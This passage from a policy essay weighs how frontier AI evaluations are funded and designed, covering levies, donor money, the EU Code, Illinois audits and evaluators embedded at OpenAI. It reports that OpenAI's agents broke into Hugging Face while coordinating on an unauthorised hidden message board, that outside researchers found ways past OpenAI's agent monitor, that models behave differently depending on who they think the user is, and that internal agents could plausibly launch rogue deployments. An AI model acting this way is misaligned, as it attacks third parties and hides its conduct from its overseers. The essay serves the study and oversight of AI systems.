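The third row resembles METR's position. Under the Code, signatories should give evaluators access and computing power for the tests, so free use for that purpose cannot disqualify an evaluator. Free use for unrelated research is a separate benefit, and an evaluator could avoid the question of whether it is disqualifying by paying for that use. The AI Office may settle some of these cases, because the European Commission has invited experts to a workshop to help develop independence and qualification requirements for external evaluators.

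### Levies and pooled funds

Apollo presents its fees as suitable for now, until the field is mature enough for other mechanisms to be promising. One such mechanism is a levy, a compulsory charge on developers that a public body spends on testing. Illinois will charge large developers a fee from January 2027. An earlier print of the Illinois General Assembly's bill makes each of them pay a pro rata share of the state's cost of administering the law. A legislature could add the cost of evaluators to that fee. If eight developers split an $8 million testing budget equally, each would pay $1 million, as in the middle Illinois estimate, but the state would choose the evaluator and no developer could dismiss it.

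However, an evaluator funded only by this levy would depend on the state, and a new governor or a budget dispute could end its work. The state might also spend the money on its own inspectors, in which case evaluators would gain nothing. Developers would object that they were paying for tests they had no say in. The levy is meant to deny them that say, but their objection would be stronger if they also had to buy their own tests to satisfy the EU Code.

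The pooled industry fund proposed in Tech Policy Press would avoid the need for a new tax, and a harsh report on one developer would cost an evaluator less than under a direct contract. But if five companies contributed equally and one left after a bad report, the fund would lose 20 percent of its income, and its managers would know this when they chose the next evaluator. Making contributions compulsory would solve that problem by turning the fund into a levy.

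A fund also does little to protect an evaluator whose findings threaten the whole industry, because all the contributors might dislike them. For example, METR concluded in its risk report that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission. The Gujarat result is only partly encouraging here, because the trial did not test a central pool alone.

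### Donors and public money

METR's $71 million shows that donors can supply large sums quickly. It is more than the whole EU testing market in the earlier illustration, which was at most €48 million a year. Donor funding also lets an evaluator investigate subjects that no developer would pay it to study.

But much of the new philanthropic money may come from the AI industry itself. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming dependent on AI companies' valuations. This dependence is weaker than one created by a fee, since a foundation may have no stake in any one report. Still, a fall in AI share prices could shrink the budgets of many evaluators at once, possibly while developers were cutting their own safety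 spending. METR's ban on gifts from developers' employees reduces this exposure but may not remove it, because former employees can donate money from the same shares.

Donor funding can also be criticized as unfair, because donors pay for evaluations that very rich companies such as OpenAI or Google could easily afford. Donors can't be expected to pay for testing every model for every risk, and they may prefer to fund original research over the yearly repeat tests that compliance requires.

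Governments could pay instead. The European think tank interface wants the AI Office and EU member states to build a market for third-party assessment through competitions, grants and other funding, and to consider expanding government testing. It cites an estimate that AI assurance in general will be worth $276 billion a year by 2030. The frontier market in the earlier illustrations is thousands of times smaller, so the estimate is a poor guide to what METR or Apollo could earn. Grants would help with the staff shortage because they can pay for training before any developer orders a test.

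Public funding also creates conflicts of interest. METR advises the AI Office on how to assess loss-of-control risk and is also one of the few organisations that could carry out those assessments for signatories. Even an honest evaluator in that position could recommend the methods it already uses. The AI Office could reduce the problem by publishing the advice and asking competing evaluators to comment before it adopts a method.

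## Does compliance demand favour checklists over open-ended testing?

Mandates could bring evaluators more money and still make their work less useful. The argument for expecting this runs as follows:

1. Developers buy the cheapest service that satisfies the rule.
2. Regulators can verify a fixed procedure more easily than an open inquiry, so a fixed procedure will usually satisfy the rule.
3. Evaluators specialise in what sells.
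4. Exploratory work therefore loses staff and money.

Brundage and colleagues, who support audits, also warn that frontier auditing could "devolve into a checkbox exercise". But the argument applies to some of the new rules much more than others.

### Three rules side by side

| | EU Code | Illinois Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider examines | The model, risk by risk | The developer's conduct | Whether internal controls work |
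| Who chooses the method | Signatory and evaluator, by agreement | The auditor, within auditing standards | Not settled |
| Time allowed | "Adequate", with 20 business days as an example | No minimum, one audit a year | No minimum |
| Publication | Full report to the AI Office, public summary only where necessary | Summary and redacted report | None promised |
| Maximum cost of breach | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million | No legal penalty |

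The Illinois audit comes closest to a checklist, because the auditor compares what a developer did with what it promised. The EU Code, as written, is the best counterexample because it requires open-ended testing, though it doesn't clearly require outsiders to do it.

The accord is an exception. In November 2026 OpenAI let four outside organisations begin work inside the company, which it presents as honouring the accord, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Their work is far more exploratory than an Illinois audit, even though the accord carries no fine. The accord probably did little to bring this about, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised embedded evaluators on 12 September, more than two weeks before the companies signed it.

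### What a fine can buy

For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the largest EU fine would be $300 million, or 11 days of revenue. Illinois's first penalty of $1 million would be about 53 minutes of revenue.

Illinois does not require a test, so suppose that the developer promises one in its framework and the penalty is for breaking that promise. The developer can choose between two services, and the figures for both are invented. A short benchmark run costs $300,000 and causes no delay. A thorough investigation costs $10 million, made up of a $1 million fee, $800,000 for the risks of disclosure, and $8.2 million for a three-day delay, again assuming that each day of delay costs a tenth of a day's revenue.

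If the chance of a penalty is again 40 percent without a test and 5 percent with one, buying a test saves an expected 35 percent of the fine. In the EU that is $105 million, more than either service costs. In Illinois it is $350,000, which is $50,000 more than the benchmark costs but far less than the investigation costs.

But the developer also has to choose between the two services. The investigation costs $9.7 million more, so it is only worth buying if it reduces the chance of a fine by more than the benchmark does.

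| Fine at stake | Extra reduction needed to justify the investigation |
|---|---|
| EU, maximum ($300 million) | 3.2 percentage points |
| EU, a tenth of the maximum ($30 million) | 32 percentage points |
| Illinois, later violation ($3 million) | Impossible, over 100 points |
| Illinois, first violation ($1 million) | Impossible, over 100 points |

If the AI Office accepts any independent evaluation as good enough, open-ended testing lowers the expected fine no more than a benchmark does, so the developer buys the benchmark even with $300 million at stake. A bigger fine makes developers buy more testing, but they buy better testing only if the regulator can tell the difference. In Illinois, the fine is too small to justify paying for better testing, however good the regulator's judgement.

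### Developers that buy to learn

These figures leave out what the developer might learn, and this omission most weakens the argument's claim that developers buy the cheapest service. If the thorough investigation would cut the chance of a $500 million accident by two percentage points, it is worth the extra money even without a fine.

Developers do accept open-ended work. In October 2026 METR reported that its three-week attempt, with Redwood Research, to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents had found a number of new vulnerabilities. None of the mandates required the exercise, which took OpenAI staff time and meant showing outsiders a sensitive system. It is poor evidence of willingness to pay, however, because METR charges no fee.

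Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, is better evidence of what a developer would pay for. It is one of the four organisations in OpenAI's November programme and will help monitor and debug training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

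A developer can evidently value exploratory research very highly when it helps its engineers. But the developer doesn't need the researchers to be independent or the results to be public, so its demand could sustain open-ended work while doing little for outside scrutiny.

### Can a regulator check an open inquiry?

An official can compare a benchmark score with a threshold in a few minutes. Judging a report on open-ended testing requires someone who can guess what the evaluators failed to look for, and the AI Office's safety unit is small.

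However, an official can check the conditions of open-ended work without judging its content. Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies the behaviour of AI models, is another of the four organisations inside OpenAI. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. It will document its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. An official could see from such a document that, for example, the evaluators had six weeks and OpenAI refused two requests. The document would show if an engagement lasted only three days, but not if an evaluator had plenty of time and wasted it.

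A fixed process can also lead to findings that nobody specified in advance. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a standard set of interview questions, a rubric of good practice and a report template. They applied these to a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and found problems particular to each system. They also concluded that assessors need flexibility in how they apply the process. The evidence is early, since the designers ran both trials themselves and added only six expert interviews. Neither system resembled a frontier model.

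Shared standards would make results easier to compare, which regulators would welcome. Buck points out that comparison pressures companies to behave better but also discourages them from sharing private information, because a frank company may look worse than a secretive one. An assessor could respond by marking companies down for secrecy, but the marks would then no longer be the assessor's best guess about the risk, and companies could dismiss them as ignorant. Buck gives the example of the rating site AI Lab Watch, which some Google DeepMind staff found less credible because it marked Google down on security for disclosing little.

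### Whether evaluators follow the money

Apollo Research has so far moved the other way, and now ranks evaluations below its research on future scheming. An evaluator without Apollo's investors, donors and product would find it harder to set those priorities.

Fees could still subsidise research. Suppose an evaluator sells ten compliance tests a year at $300,000 each and spends $240,000 delivering each one. The $600,000 surplus pays for two researchers at $300,000 each, while eight other people deliver the tests. If competitors push the price down to $250,000, the surplus falls to $100,000, a third of one researcher's cost. Competitors can easily copy a fixed test, and may automate it as auditors in New York did with their bias audits, so its price is likely to fall. Fees are therefore best able to subsidise research when the evaluator sells something that competitors can't easily reproduce.

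A shortage of specialists threatens exploratory work more than a shortage of money does. If the EU duty occupies a large share of the field's few specialists, the researchers donors want to fund may be busy running tests for a Model Report, even if grants stay at the same level.

### Models that notice who is asking

Some recent experiments suggest what fixed tests might miss. In August 2026 Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, working with Transluce, published a study of whether models behave differently depending on who they think the user is. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can include the user's email address in the text the model reads. They tested 280 user identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people at the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans.

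The tasks had nothing to do with the user. The model had to predict its own behaviour in dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade answers, and respond to borderline requests. Each identity got 100 items per task. With well-known AI people, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said, and it graded answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. These shifts are small, but some individuals had much larger ones. Claude was 5 points less confident with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of its character. It treated her borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often than an ordinary user's, and those of the linguist Emily Bender 14 points more often. Safety researchers were only 23 of the 280 identities but had eight of the ten largest overall effects.

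Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower for Askell in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Reading the models' reasoning did not reliably reveal the cause. The user's identity came up in 30 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning records, but in less than 3 percent of those from the latest Claude and GPT models.

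A benchmark full of invented names would miss the ways a model's behaviour changes with the user's identity. But open-ended testing has the same problem, perhaps a worse one, because a famous safety researcher who probes a model from a personal account is the kind of user who changes its behaviour most. Zhong and colleagues found the effect by repeating a fixed set of items and changing only the user's identity. Their study is a good argument for letting someone ask a new question and then making it a standard test. An evaluator could now run every benchmark under several identities at little extra cost. Zhong and colleagues add that the effects were not obviously harmful in the situations they tested.

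The wording of a test also affects its results. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built a benchmark called RealityTest to see whether AI systems admit to being AI, and ran it on 17 text models and six speech models. The phrasing of the question explained 26 to 37 percent of the variation in responses, while the choice of model explained 10 to 18 percent. If a regulator accepted a narrow set of questions, a developer could pass or fail largely because of their phrasing.

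Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that testers need to sample a model when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the identity study, is less convinced, because random samples of ordinary use don't reveal new problems before they happen.

### The Hugging Face break-in

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, coordinating the attack over several days on an unauthorised shared message board. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand what the agents had done and why. A list of tests written the previous spring is unlikely to have included a search for secret message boards.

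Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) draws a different lesson, arguing that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might do its worst damage inside the company, long before release, and much of the risk depends on the controls around the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is correct.

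The incident is therefore weaker evidence against checklists than it first appears. Even excellent open-ended testing of the final model would also have come too late. A routine checklist for the test environment might have found the hole the agents used, if someone had tried each network route in June. The EU Code clearly requires outside evaluation only before a model goes on the market, so a developer could comply fully, using the most exploratory evaluators available, and still have the same accident.

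### Unpaid exploration: the Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 is the clearest example of open-ended work across several companies. Its warning about small rogue deployments was based partly on private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, such as how they used their most capable models internally.

No client paid for the report, which is good evidence that exploratory work does not need customers. Compliance demand has not yet crowded out such work at METR.

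But compliance demand would be unlikely to pay for a report like this. Buck classifies it as "very hard (deliberately)" to compare between developers, and notes that it does not attribute some of its findings to particular companies. This probably made it easier for four competitors to grant access. An official who wanted to know whether Google had met its duties under the EU Code could do little with an unattributed finding. Regulators need results for each company to enforce the rules, but insisting on them may make companies less candid.

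METR has since turned part of this work into a method. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sets out three questions on which developers should produce evidence: whether training may be hiding worse misbehaviour, whether internal agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. An evaluator can ask each developer the same questions and still choose different ways of answering them.

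### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluation goes further by placing outsiders in the company for weeks or months. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed it on 12 September 2026 as a way to verify that companies were slowing down. According to Krywko, Amodei offered evaluators access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Charnock and colleagues recommend that such assessments be continuous, with detailed reports at least every quarter.

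Apollo's version offers a way around the choice between checklists and free exploration. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the developer makes specific safety claims and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify them. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine four:

- Training did not reward subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
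- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

To check the claim about internal use, an evaluator following a checklist might count the alerts from OpenAI's monitoring system, find none and mark the claim as true. But METR and Redwood had just found ways past that system, so an absence of alerts proves little. An evaluator free to choose the method could search conversations that never triggered an alert. A regulator can follow the same claim from year to year, while the evaluator can change the search whenever they think of a better one.

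Embedded evaluation takes far more labour than a standard test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months. A team of five that spent the EU Code's 20 business days on one risk would use about five person-months.

The access is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce will have six weeks with a handful of models, starting in early December, and says this is not comparable to employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal chat. If an employee outside an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.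 OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Restrictions on publishing may matter more. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is the kind of model that broke into Hugging Face, though the oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which is valuable because readers can at least see where information is missing.

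Critics also fear that evaluators who share an office with the staff will stop criticising them. Chiodo described auditors who get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Friday and come to regard the staff as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But an evaluator has little chance to understand a complicated company in a short visit, so in-depth evaluation carries some risk of capture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the company's protocols. These measures address job offers better than friendships with staff.

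More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published six days after Amodei's essay. They want several evaluator organisations embedded in each company, with the same access as senior staff who do similar work and funding that continues when the findings are unflattering. They also think an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer.

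This last condition makes cross-subsidy harder. If an evaluator sold a developer $1 million of routine compliance tests a year and used the surplus for research, it might have to give up that contract before it could work inside the company. With perhaps five to fifteen developers in the market, some evaluators would have to choose between selling checklist tests and doing the deepest open-ended work. Transluce avoids the problem for now by taking no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the costs of computing, equipment and workspace.

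### Making the cheapest test a better one

A regulator could also raise the minimum. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels that describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels they rely on the company less and examine the whole organisation, and at the highest they can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, the best of current practice, for frontier AI generally, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Nobody can yet carry out audits at levels 3 and 4.

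A level could become a box to tick. To prevent that, Brundage and colleagues want a standard process in which auditors still choose their own methods and measures. They also want a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies, and they want findings to lapse when their assumptions stop being true, such as after a model update.

The Center for Democracy and Technology points out that assessors can't easily predict how people will use or misuse a system, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most and how they might arise. These are reasons to be cautious about fixing the content of tests too early. A rule that required a level of access and independence for assessors would be safer than one that required a particular benchmark, because regulators would not have to settle those disagreements first.

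In the example of the $10 billion developer, suppose a rule accepted only the thorough investigation and not the $300,000 benchmark. Under the maximum EU fine, the developer would buy the investigation, because it would cost $10 million and save an expected $105 million. Under Illinois's first penalty, the expected saving would still be $350,000, so a developer that cared only about the fine would buy nothing.
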